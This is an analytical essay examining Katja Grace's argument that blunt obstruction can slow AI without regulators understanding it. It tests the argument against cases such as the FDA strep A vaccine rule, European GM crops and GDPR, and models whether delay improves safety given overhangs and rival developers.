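# Katja Grace's argument that slowing AI does not require understanding it

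## What Grace argued in 2022

Katja Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) is a long essay addressed to people who worry that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Some of them doubted that governments could help, because they thought regulators knew too little about advanced AI to write the right rules. In a five-paragraph passage headed "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", Grace answered that someone who only wants to slow down a whole field doesn't need good rules, because bad rules and public dislike also slow it down.

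Obstruction is anything that slows a field of work, intentionally or not, such as rules, lost funding or public disapproval. Discernment is the ability to tell dangerous AI projects from harmless or useful ones and to aim rules accordingly. A misaimed rule is a regulation that targets the wrong thing because the people who wrote it misunderstand the technology. In the passage, Grace defends blunt slowing, which means slowing a whole area of AI work without sorting the dangerous parts from the rest.

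### The essay and the post behind it

Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said its big questions include whether AI is likely to destroy humanity's future and whether AI progress will come in jumps. The project mostly works on easier questions that help answer those, such as how fast cotton gins improved and whether Eli Whitney's was really a leap. Grace has also written a catalogue of counterarguments to the standard case for AI doom. In the interview, she recalled once estimating about a 19% chance that the world would be destroyed, though she thought her estimate might have risen since.

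In her 2022 essay, Grace argued that people worried about AI were applying a double standard. By her account, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligent machine. When that proved hard and someone suggested stopping the dangerous machine from being built, they replied that this was hopeless because it would require coordinating so many people. She thought that people willing to attempt such difficult engineering should not dismiss the politics for being difficult. In the essay, she goes through the reasons she had heard for not even considering a slowdown and disputes most of them. She puts much less effort into proving that a slowdown would be good.

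She was partly answering "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August. Alexander compared AI to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more capable. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the AI Impacts blog, adds that the two camps in AI also share a long-term hope for a technological utopia, which makes them much closer than oil companies and environmentalists are. This closeness partly explains why it was awkward to suggest slowing AI down.

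Alexander then laid out the case for behaving more like environmentalists, which included an early version of Grace's argument, four months before she made it. He wrote that people might push for regulation because they trust the government's wisdom, or because they expect "burdensome rules that hamstring the industry". The second reason doesn't require anyone to be wise. His examples of such rules were the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power.

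Grace summarises his three reasons against slowing AI. First, a campaign would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, letting others take the lead. Second, coordinating the whole world looks wildly difficult. Third, agitating against AI researchers would betray friends whose goodwill keeps safety on the agenda inside the companies. The complaint about ignorant regulators comes last in a separate list of opinions she had picked up from other people, and she answers it in the passage on obstruction.

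### Three senses of slowing

Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI. AI progress could slow in general, as it would if funding declined. Effort could shift away from the work that leads most directly to risky outcomes, for instance if concern about very large AI models spread and people and money moved to other projects. Or whole categories of work could stop until it was possible to be strongly confident that they were safe, which might never happen for an intrinsically unsafe system.

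Only a general slowdown requires no judgment about risk. Shifting effort away from risky work requires knowing which work is risky. In Grace's example, people sort work by model size, a crude measure of danger, and if that measure is wrong, the effort moves to the wrong place. Halting a category until it is safe requires even more judgment, because somebody has to define the category and later decide whether the evidence is good enough to lift the halt.

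Some of the practical measures Grace suggests are blunt, such as restricting the supply of computing power or spreading the view that AI is heading somewhere dangerous. Others require people who know the field, such as moving investment from ever larger models into theory, or writing precautions for specific future situations, as biologists did when they agreed rules for early genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s.

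This is somewhat awkward later in the essay, when Grace defends herself against the charge of Luddism. She argues that a good vision of the future includes the excellent technologies and leaves out the terrible ones, and that keeping out an AI that is likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. That is a good defence of rejecting particular technologies, but blunt slowing would presumably also affect the narrow medical AI that she hopes will go on improving. She could consistently want selective slowing and settle for the blunt kind, but the toothpaste comparison would not defend the blunt kind.

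### The argument, premise by premise

The objection concerns both regulators and the public. Regulators might not know much about how future AI will work, and might then stick stubbornly to the wrong rules. (Grace notes elsewhere that everyone is ignorant about advanced AI, partly because it doesn't exist yet.) Members of the public might have vague worries that "call for impotent solutions and distract from the real disaster". Grace replies "I don't buy it", and her reasons can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

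1. The aim is only "to slow down a broad area of activity".
2. Misaimed rules commonly do this by accident. When people botch the regulation of something, "a usual outcome is that many things are randomly slower than hoped".
3. Social dislike does it too. Genetic engineering has suffered seriously from people not liking it, and hardly any of them needed to know how it works.
4. Both are cases of a general rule: "there are many more ways for a thing to be dysfunctional than functional".

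She concludes from these that broad efforts to slow things near AI would slow AI progress on net, "even if poorly aimed".

The first premise sets the goal, and a reader who wants something more specific than a general slowdown can reject the argument at that point. The second and third are claims about what usually happens, which Grace offers as a guess and an impression. Her only example in the passage is genetic engineering, but elsewhere in the essay she lists many technologies that caution has held back. The fourth premise explains why the second and third should be true. The historical record alone might support them if the fourth were false, but without them the fourth would be a general truth that doesn't apply to AI.

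Elsewhere, Grace writes that broad condemnation of AI progress would "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". For example, a graduate who takes a job in another field because her friends dislike AI slows AI very slightly, even if neither she nor her friends know what a neural network is.

The reply answers the charge that bad remedies are impotent better than the charge that they distract. A misaimed rule that slows the field anyway isn't impotent. But some rules don't slow the field at all. If a law required a warning label on every chatbot, developers could comply in an afternoon, and the law might use up the political attention that a stricter one needed. Premise 2 describes only "a usual outcome" of botched regulation, so it allows for such cases but doesn't estimate how common they are.

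Grace adds that speeding up a specific thing would be "a very different story" and might well require understanding it. This limit matters because most people who want AI to go slower also want protective work to go faster, meaning anything that lowers the danger from advanced AI, including safety research, institutions, law and public understanding. Her point would apply to speeding up safety research. It seems to follow that reliably sparing safety research from a slowdown would also require understanding it, since a regulator who wanted to exempt it from a general rule would first have to recognise it.

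### Easy to break, easy to slow

The fourth premise sounds the most like common sense. Grace's everyday examples are a car, a country and a conversation, each of which takes far less understanding to mess up than to run well. If someone who knows nothing about engines pulls a random part out of a car's engine, the car will very likely run worse. Hardly any of the possible ways to put a few thousand parts together make a working car, so a random change to one that works will nearly always make it worse. This counting argument is right as far as it goes.

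If the part came from the brakes, though, the car is now badly broken but can go exactly as fast as before. Only some of the ways to be dysfunctional involve being slow. Under a bad rule, AI companies might become more secretive or more careless without slowing down. So something can be easy to break without being easy to slow, and the argument also requires that most of the damage rules do takes the form of delay. That is quite plausible for ordinary regulation, since forms, approvals and lawyers take time whatever else they achieve. But it is a fact about what regulation is like, which is premise 2 again, and it doesn't follow from the counting.

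The car also has a driver who wants to get somewhere. A missing part delays her until she finds a replacement or catches a bus, whichever is quicker. A stranger who removes a part without understanding engines will probably cause her trouble, but we can't tell from this how long it will last. A rich AI company has the equivalent of mechanics on call and several bus routes. The bus might occasionally even be faster. For example, a rule that made computing power expensive could push researchers towards methods that need less of it.

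Grace has a partial answer to this. She thinks people push against obstacles less hard than the usual picture of economic forces implies, and her example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious, high-effort attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. She also complains that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any obstacle that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless, when an obstacle that only delays a project still has an effect. That seems right, but it leaves open how long the delay would be, which can't be determined from Premise 4.

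### From slower to safer

None of the four premises is about danger, so the same reasoning would apply to slowing the design of bicycles. The argument concludes only that AI progress would be slower. To address the fear of extinction, it needs another premise, that extra time lowers the risk. Grace argues for this separately, under the heading "Buying time is big", on the grounds that research, politics and public opinion would all have longer to improve. She also lists reasons why faster progress might be safer. She finds them plausible but knows of no decisive analysis, and says they "could basically all go either way".

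In the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Grace described a case where slowing AI could do harm. If people mostly slowed the consequences of AI while the more basic process of improvement continued, she said, "that could be worse". Earlier in the interview she had suggested that AI progress might really depend on how much hardware there is and how cheap it gets. If so, companies that agreed not to build the next large language model would not slow the underlying progress, but would only stop everyone else from seeing it.

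This is a problem for blunt slowing in particular. Regulators who don't understand a technology tend to regulate the part they can see, which for AI is the released product. A misaimed rule could then hold back products but leave research and hardware alone, and the regulators would believe they had slowed AI. Actually slowing AI may therefore require a little understanding of it, enough to know where progress happens.

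Grace wrote that she would "tentatively expect" poorly aimed efforts to have the net effect of slowing AI. She "could go either way" on whether any near-term intervention to slow AI was a good idea, though her tentative guess was yes, and she said her main point was just that people should think about it. She was more confident that there were no good grounds for dismissing the idea at once, and the passage on obstruction is meant to rebut one reason for doing so. By November 2026 she hedged less, writing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the result of mis-regulation is "very often" unintended slowing.

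## Whether uninformed obstruction slows technologies

Grace's evidence that bad rules and public dislike slow technologies is mostly a list of about ten valuable fields. She guesses that research or uptake in these fields has been drastically slower than it could have been because people worried about safety or ethics. The list includes medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, recreational drugs and several kinds of weapon.

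She uses the list to show that holding back a technology is ordinary, and it does that well. It is weaker evidence that people can do so without understanding the technology, because in some of the cases the people holding it back were experts. The clearest example is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists who worked on it organised a moratorium themselves, and after the Asilomar conference in 1975 they followed guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Their restraint doesn't show whether people who lack that knowledge can slow a technology. The same goes for most of the weapons, since governments had expert advice when they gave them up.

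Public dislike explains much of what happened to genetically modified food, and probably a good deal of what happened to fracking and nuclear power. Misaimed rules are harder to find on the list. One is an American rule on strep A vaccines. Grace also complains that European data law and ethics review added "maybe more than half" of the effort of running a survey, though she concedes that she may have misunderstood the rules. Researchers have estimated the effects of the vaccine rule, resistance to genetically modified crops, and the data law.

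### A vaccine rule that developers misread

Strep A is a bacterium that causes sore throats and can later lead to fatal heart damage. Grace writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Medical authors give much the same account. *Recent Advances in the Rheumatic Fever and Rheumatic Heart Disease Continuum*, for instance, reports that the FDA stopped trials for over 30 years.

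In *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), the FDA explained that it had never intended its rule on strep A to cover purified vaccines, but that developers had perceived it that way. The rule grew out of a review in the 1970s, when an expert panel assessed old bacterial mixtures that doctors gave for colds, asthma and arthritis. Nobody had ever set a standard of potency for the mixtures, and the panel thought the strep A in them was an unacceptable risk. But it said it was not condemning purified strep A vaccines, which researchers were then testing in controlled studies. In January 1979 the FDA turned the panel's conclusion into a rule. According to *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, the rule prohibited strep A "organisms or their derivatives", a phrase that could easily cover the purified vaccines. The FDA withdrew the rule with effect from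 June 2006.

The panel was also relying on weak evidence. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) describes the Boston trial that had caused most of the alarm. Between 1965 and 1967, doctors vaccinated 21 healthy children who were siblings of rheumatic fever patients. Two developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The trial had no control group, so the doctors compared the children with an older set of unvaccinated siblings. Rheumatic fever followed 3 of 18 strep throats in the vaccinated children and 5 of 447 in the older set. The difference is worrying, but one of the sick children had caught a strain already linked to rheumatic fever, and the doctors reported nothing about 85 other siblings they could have used for comparison.

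The experts understood the difference between a crude mixture and a purified vaccine, but that distinction was lost somewhere between their report and the people who read the rule. This fits Grace's argument well, since nobody had to intend the obstruction. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes an older case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He writes that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

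It is less clear how much the vaccine rule slowed the development of strep A vaccines. Trials in the 1970s, in which researchers deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the bacterium, had found efficacy of up to 89%. The rule then stood for 27 years. Asturias and colleagues count more than 200,000 participants in strep A vaccine trials over roughly the past century, but the five modern trials enrolled fewer than 200 people in total. None of the five found a serious safety problem.

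However, *The Thousand Faces of Invasive Group A Streptococcal Infections* reports that there was still no licensed vaccine nearly two decades after the rule ended. In *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, Vekemans, Gouvea-Reis and colleagues (2019) list other obstacles, such as the great variety of strains, the lack of a good animal model and a market too uncertain to attract companies. They also give a figure of 500,000 deaths a year, while Asturias and colleagues give 639,000. Grace's number is therefore about right for deaths from the disease, but it doesn't measure deaths caused by the rule. "Banned" is also too strong, because the FDA mentions purified preparations that were under investigation in 2005, when the rule was still in force. The rule very probably caused some delay, which could have been a few years or most of the 27.

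### Crops that Europeans did not want

The slowdown is easier to measure for genetically modified crops. European regulators stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. In *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) found that the number of notices developers filed before planting a trial fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. They attributed the fall mainly to this unofficial moratorium. A news item reposted by GMWatch, *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, gives the figures as 254 notices in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. Developers in the United States were filing between 900 and 1,100 a year.

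European researchers surveyed companies and institutes about the projects they had cancelled, and the top three reasons were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Philippe Busquin, then the European research commissioner, said in Times Higher Education's *Commission calls on EU Member States to intensify efforts in life sciences* that 39% of respondents, and 61% of private companies, had cancelled research on modified organisms in the previous four years. He thought that strict new laws had dealt with the public's concerns and that the decline could now be reversed. But GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), another reposted news item, describes a steep decline in most member states even after the revised rules came into force in 2001. The trials had shown nothing unusual, but people were reluctant to plant because they feared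 that someone would destroy the crop. The numbers rose later, partly because new countries joined the Union, as the European Commission's *Literature review* (2008) notes.

Whether the regulators had misunderstood anything is disputed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the risk of a modified organism depends mostly on the organism's characteristics, and that scientists have long agreed on this. If so, a rule that applies to a crop because of the technique used to make it is aimed at the wrong thing. The public was a bit more discriminating than Grace's "not liking anything in the vicinity" suggests. A 2002 poll described in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* found weak support for biotechnology in food and strong support for it in medicine. People could make that distinction without knowing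 any genetics, because it only required knowing what the product was for.

Obstruction seems to have slowed agricultural biotechnology, but it affected the crops that had prompted the worry less than other products. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a study of 558 innovations meant to improve the product itself, such as its nutritional content or how it ripens. This work levelled off around 1998 and then declined. The researchers linked the drop to the halt in European approvals and its effect on regulators elsewhere, although those regulators were mostly worried about early pest-control crops. Crops that resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller had moved through development relatively quickly. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study, so some caution is sensible.

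### Apps under the data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the missing apps can't all have been low-quality.

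The law covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so Janßen and colleagues struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison. Something else in 2018 might therefore explain part of the drop. But new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which makes a policy change at Google an unlikely cause. And in their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, while one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

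Venture investment in the EU also fell after GDPR. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021) reports 26.1% fewer venture deals a month in the EU, relative to the United States, with the largest effects in the first six months. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors pulled back from European ventures but partly offset this by investing alongside local partners. The technology think tank ITIF (2025) puts the drop in European deals led by Americans at 21%.

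This law is an awkward example of ignorance because it worked to some extent. Apps became less intrusive, although they had already been moving that way. If lawmakers got something wrong, it was how much the law would cost. Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* reports that in 2012 the European Commission expected a single set of rules to save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, while the British government thought the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits. The case is good evidence that rules slow things down by accident, but it doesn't show that badly informed rules do so more than well-informed ones.

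Fewer apps reached the store, but smartphones kept improving. The law therefore held back products more than the underlying technology, and Grace feared that an AI slowdown might do the same.

### Who gives up when the law is unclear

In all three cases, much of the slowing seems to have come from people not knowing what the law allowed. Vaccine developers thought a rule applied to them when it didn't. Crop researchers named the unclear legal situation as a top reason for cancelling projects. Among the German app developers, 36% complained that they didn't know the details of the regulation. This supports Grace's argument, since a regulator who doesn't understand a technology is quite likely to write an unclear rule about it.

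But the people who gave up often had little to gain by carrying on. Strep A vaccines had a poor market, European shoppers didn't want genetically modified food, and by Janßen and colleagues' reasoning the apps that disappeared when the law took effect mostly had few users. A company that expected to make billions from a strep A vaccine would presumably have asked the FDA what the rule meant, and might have had an answer within weeks rather than 27 years. If uncertainty is what slows technologies, a confusing AI law should discourage a start-up or a university group much more than a company with a large legal department.

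### The cases that nobody lists

Grace's claim about the "usual outcome" depends on how often attempts to slow a technology succeed, but her list includes only successes. To estimate the success rate, we would also need to count the botched rules that made no difference. These are much harder to collect, because few economists would spend years studying a law that everyone ignored.

Maas thinks the record is biased in the opposite direction. In Verfassungsblog, he argues that we remember the weapons that governments built and the arms treaties that failed, but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet precursor of the internet and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

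Both biases could be real, because they concern different questions. Maas asks how often people leave a promising technology alone, for any reason, and he may well be right that it happens more than we think. But his reasons include bureaucratic infighting, high costs and fashion, and hardly any involve a regulator who misunderstood the technology. Some of his cases may not be restraint at all. For example, he suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further than the electric cars of the time.

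American controls on computer chips show how rich, determined companies can get around a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed a chip called the H800 that stayed just inside the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on about two thousand of them. American officials tightened the limits a year later. Still, Chinese developers might have gone even faster without the controls.

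### Whether AI is too valuable to slow

Grace quotes a version of the most common reason for thinking AI is different. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation of research towards human-level AI to fail because everyone "likes scientific research and technological development". He wrote that it creates jobs and cures diseases, and that campaigners would be asking for less of it. He also thought that trying to regulate the research would backfire by making AI researchers see safety people as enemies.

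As a general claim about politics, the first part is wrong. A strep A vaccine would prevent disease and crop research created jobs, yet obstruction hindered both. Grace has since asked people who think technology can't be held back whether they believe the FDA doesn't slow the pharmaceutical industry. The industry is large, profitable and popular with patients, but it still spends years on trials before it can sell a drug.

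The objection is stronger when it is specifically about AI. A law that stops a future vaccine deprives people of something they have never had, and they may not notice. AI companies already have customers and investors who would notice a loss very quickly. This matters less if the law only stops companies from building larger models and leaves today's in use, because most of what people lose is again something they don't have yet. But investors have paid for the larger models in advance, and they would surely complain.

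Maas concedes in Verfassungsblog that restraint has come more easily when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Campaigners could most plausibly change the last condition, public dislike.

Grace's best counterexample to the idea that governments won't hold back a useful technology is the genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive but which hardly any country pursues, even without an explicit agreement. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. But any advantage from editing babies would take decades to arrive, and a government can expect one from AI much sooner. I think the example shows that rivalry doesn't always push states to develop a technology, but it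 can't show that they would hold back on AI.

Local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, is the nearest thing to a live test of Grace's argument. Residents usually object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, and they don't need a view about superintelligence to do so. They can stop a particular building, but this may not slow AI, because a company that loses in one county can often apply in another. Adding up the value of the blocked projects would therefore exaggerate the effect, especially if a company had proposed the same data centre in several places. A better measure would be how far the computing power brought into use fell short of companies' plans because of opposition, rather than a lack of chips or electricity. A state-wide ban would be harder to get round than a county's, because the company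 would have to find land and a power supply in another state.

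## Whether slower AI is safer AI

Even if obstruction slows AI, it lowers the risk of extinction only if something useful happens in the extra time. Grace thinks something probably would, even with a delay of only a couple of years.

### What extra time is good for

The most obvious use of a delay is protective work. Grace points out that an extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, so people need to spend only a tiny part of it well. She also expects relations between countries to change often enough to create new chances to cooperate every year. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020, early in the covid pandemic, so a campaign that wins a one-year delay might persuade enough people to win several more years.

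The political reasons only require time to pass. Suppose the United States and China had a 5% chance each year of agreeing to limit dangerous AI. Their chance of agreeing at some point would be about 19% over four years and 34% over eight. But relations could also get worse, and the calculation assumes that an agreement would last.

Protective work is less certain to benefit from a slowdown, because the benefit depends on when the extra time comes. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a rule that limits companies to a fixed share of their computing power for research. Most of the delay would come while AI was still fairly weak. The group would rather have it later, when rushing is more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. Similarly, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed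 in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AI as generally capable as people would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Regulators are unlikely to time a pause that precisely if they don't understand AI.

### When a blunt rule helps

A blunt rule may also slow protective work. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when this would cancel the rule's benefit.

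Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in T years at the present speed, and a blunt rule slows work on AI capabilities to a fraction c of its present speed and protective work to a fraction s. Dangerous AI then arrives after T/c years. By that time, people have done s × T/c years' worth of protective work at the present speed, instead of T years' worth. The rule multiplies protective work by s/c, so it helps only if s is greater than c.

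With T = 4 and c = 0.5, the danger arrives in eight years instead of four. If protective work keeps 70% of its speed, people get 5.6 years' worth done instead of 4. If it also falls to half speed, they get 4, the same as without the delay. At 40% they get only 3.2, so the world is less prepared even though AI is slower.

Protective work whose pace doesn't depend on AI progress benefits from any delay. A parliament that needs six years to pass an AI law would be too late for a danger four years away, but in time for one eight years away. A rule that looks harmful because it slows research can therefore be helpful overall. If a quarter of all protective work is of this kind and the rest is research at 40% speed, eight years with the rule produce 4.4 years' worth of work, slightly more than the four years' worth without it.

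Grace's argument gives no reason to expect s to be greater than c, since safety research is as easy to disrupt as any other research. If regulators can't tell safety research from other AI research, a natural first guess is that they slow both equally, and only processes that run on calendar time benefit.

The model also treats every year of protective work as equally useful. The economist Li Gan argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. Gan distinguishes the danger of each month that a powerful AI model is in use from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so people spend longer exposed to each risky model. The steps become safer only if researchers have learned something in between.

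### Four ways for regulation to backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short stories by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, describes how a rule could make things worse. In the first story, a safety researcher at an AI company suspects that a new model has undiscovered dangerous capabilities. But the regulator is holding up the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the researcher's manager threatens to fire her unless she works only on that problem.

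In the second story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator keeps refusing, but it approves huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors, which it already knows and whose requests fit its forms. In both stories, s falls further than c. The rules that hampered Grace's survey would also reduce s more than c if they took up less of AI engineers' time than of hers.

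The third story is about leakage, in which obstructed work moves to places the obstruction doesn't reach. A hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies, and researchers leave for India and Australia. Within one to four years AI is back where it was, but in countries that care less about safety. Most safety research from those years is useless because researchers did it on weak systems.

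In the last story, a licensing law bans the powerful models that anyone could download and modify. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few large companies, and three of them end up making more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. The s/c model doesn't cover this danger. A rule could give researchers much more time and still leave a handful of companies with far too much power.

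1a3orn offers the stories as patterns rather than predictions, but would strongly expect to see more than one of them if heavy regulation passed. One reader replied that the first two patterns, and maybe the last, are partly true of aircraft manufacturing, yet heavy regulation probably makes flying safer. 1a3orn answered that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes a plane safe, so lawmakers might write into law the views of whoever happened to win a political fight, or views that everyone would reject two years later.

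The aviation example is good evidence that regulation can do more good than harm despite its waste. But aviation rules help mainly because they address the causes of crashes, which investigators have studied for decades. The rules rely on discernment, so they are weak evidence that obstruction can work without it. 1a3orn's answer is similarly limited, because disagreement about what is safe is a serious problem for a detailed safety standard but much less of one for a rule that only slows everybody down.

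Simple rules may also be harder for companies to bend in their favour. Kokotajlo said in the same comments that he didn't want more AI regulation in general, because he feared the biggest companies would shape it to suit themselves. A pause appealed to him partly because it would be harder to corrupt than something more nuanced. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about limits on computing power, which would apply equally to all the leading companies. A government could more easily misuse or mismanage a rule that relied on expert judgments of each company's risk.

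### What builds up during a slowdown

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that slowing AI creates an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump later. Suppose a law limits the size of AI training runs for five years, while chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. When the law ends, a company could immediately train a model far more powerful than anything safety researchers have studied, so the five extra years would have given them no time with the models that matter.

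Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains why going faster now might make later progress more gradual. At first, training runs grow quickly because companies spend more on each one and use computing power more efficiently. Once a company is spending as much as it is willing to, growth depends mostly on better hardware, which is slower. Going faster now could bring companies to that limit sooner. Gloor still favours immediate action to govern computing power.

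Others think that speeding AI up now to avoid a sudden jump later would do more harm than the jump. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture argues that AI progress compounds, so even a small push now could make the first lethal system arrive much sooner. If every safety researcher gave such a push, the effects would add up. This is a good reason not to speed AI up on purpose, but it helps less with a slowdown that ends suddenly, because the jump can still happen.

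The size of an overhang depends on what the rule restricts. A limit on training runs lets chips accumulate, while a limit on making chips or building data centres leaves fewer to accumulate. General dislike of AI has no set end, so it seems less likely to produce a jump than a six-month pause whose end date every company knows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* counts such pauses among the tools with significant downsides. It recommends limits on the computing power companies use for research, which governments could adjust as evidence came in.

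The stockpile could even be useful. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples every year, and a company normally spends half of it on making AI more capable. A company that started a year late could follow its old path step by step with an eighth of its computing power and put the rest into safety research. But a blunt rule that has expired can't stop the company from using the rest to catch up, so something else would have to.

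*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes avoiding the timing problem by stretching a year's worth of recent progress over five to ten years and keeping that pace until superintelligence arrives. One reply was that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right date, and that a pause is simpler for governments to enforce. The overhang is a reason to prefer a steady slowdown, but governments that know little about AI would probably find a halt easier to check.

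### Followers three months behind

Leakage can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the rule covers only the leading developers, and others are three months behind. At half speed, the leaders would reach dangerous AI in eight years instead of four. The others would get there in four years and three months, so the real delay is three months.

The effect on protective work is worse. If all of that work happens where the rule applies and keeps 70% of its speed, people complete about three years' worth before the danger arrives, compared with four without the rule and 5.6 when the rule covers everyone. Protective work would have to keep about 94% of its speed for people to complete as much as they would without the rule.

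The best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are currently roughly three months behind the best models that companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

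These figures may understate the lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the followers could keep up their speed without the leaders. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates this effect for a follower six months behind. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share of what remains. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs 12 months to catch up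 instead of six.

Gan also shows that a leader that only slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, the leaders have slowed to half speed. If the followers' own research runs at less than half the leaders' old speed, they never overtake, and the danger still arrives after eight years. In Gan's scenario, the followers' research runs at about 13% of the leaders' old speed, but this isn't independent evidence because the figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take a year.

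The recent evidence is mixed. Some American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against this. The commentary is openly partisan towards the Chinese companies, and one model can't settle the matter. Still, its account suggests that the followers do a good deal of their own research, so it would be risky to assume they would stall if the leading companies slowed down.

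Leakage also complicates the advice to save the slowdown for later. In Gan's simulations of a race with a rival, a cap on monthly risk made the leading country's AI safer but raised the risk for the world, because it slowed the leader late, when AI was very powerful and the rival could catch up. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly, so this cruder rule may be better if a rival is close behind.

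Limits on AI can shift work to other companies in the same country. Shah worried that the public might demand limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, which tend to be the ones with safety teams. A company that dismissed talk of human-level AI and said it was just making powerful tools could escape the limits.

### Whether rivals have to race

Grace responds to the fear of falling behind by arguing that racing may not be in anybody's interest. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. Each player does best by building, whatever the other does. She then changes the game so that if either player builds AI, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, a loss of ten units each.

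If only one player builds, that player loses one unit, then has an even chance of losing or gaining ten, for an average of −1. The other player loses ten either way. If both build, each loses one unit and has an even chance of losing ten more, for an average of −6.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 doesn't build | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't build | 0 for each | −10 for Player 1, −1 for Player 2 |
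| Builds | −1 for Player 1, −10 for Player 2 | −6 for each |

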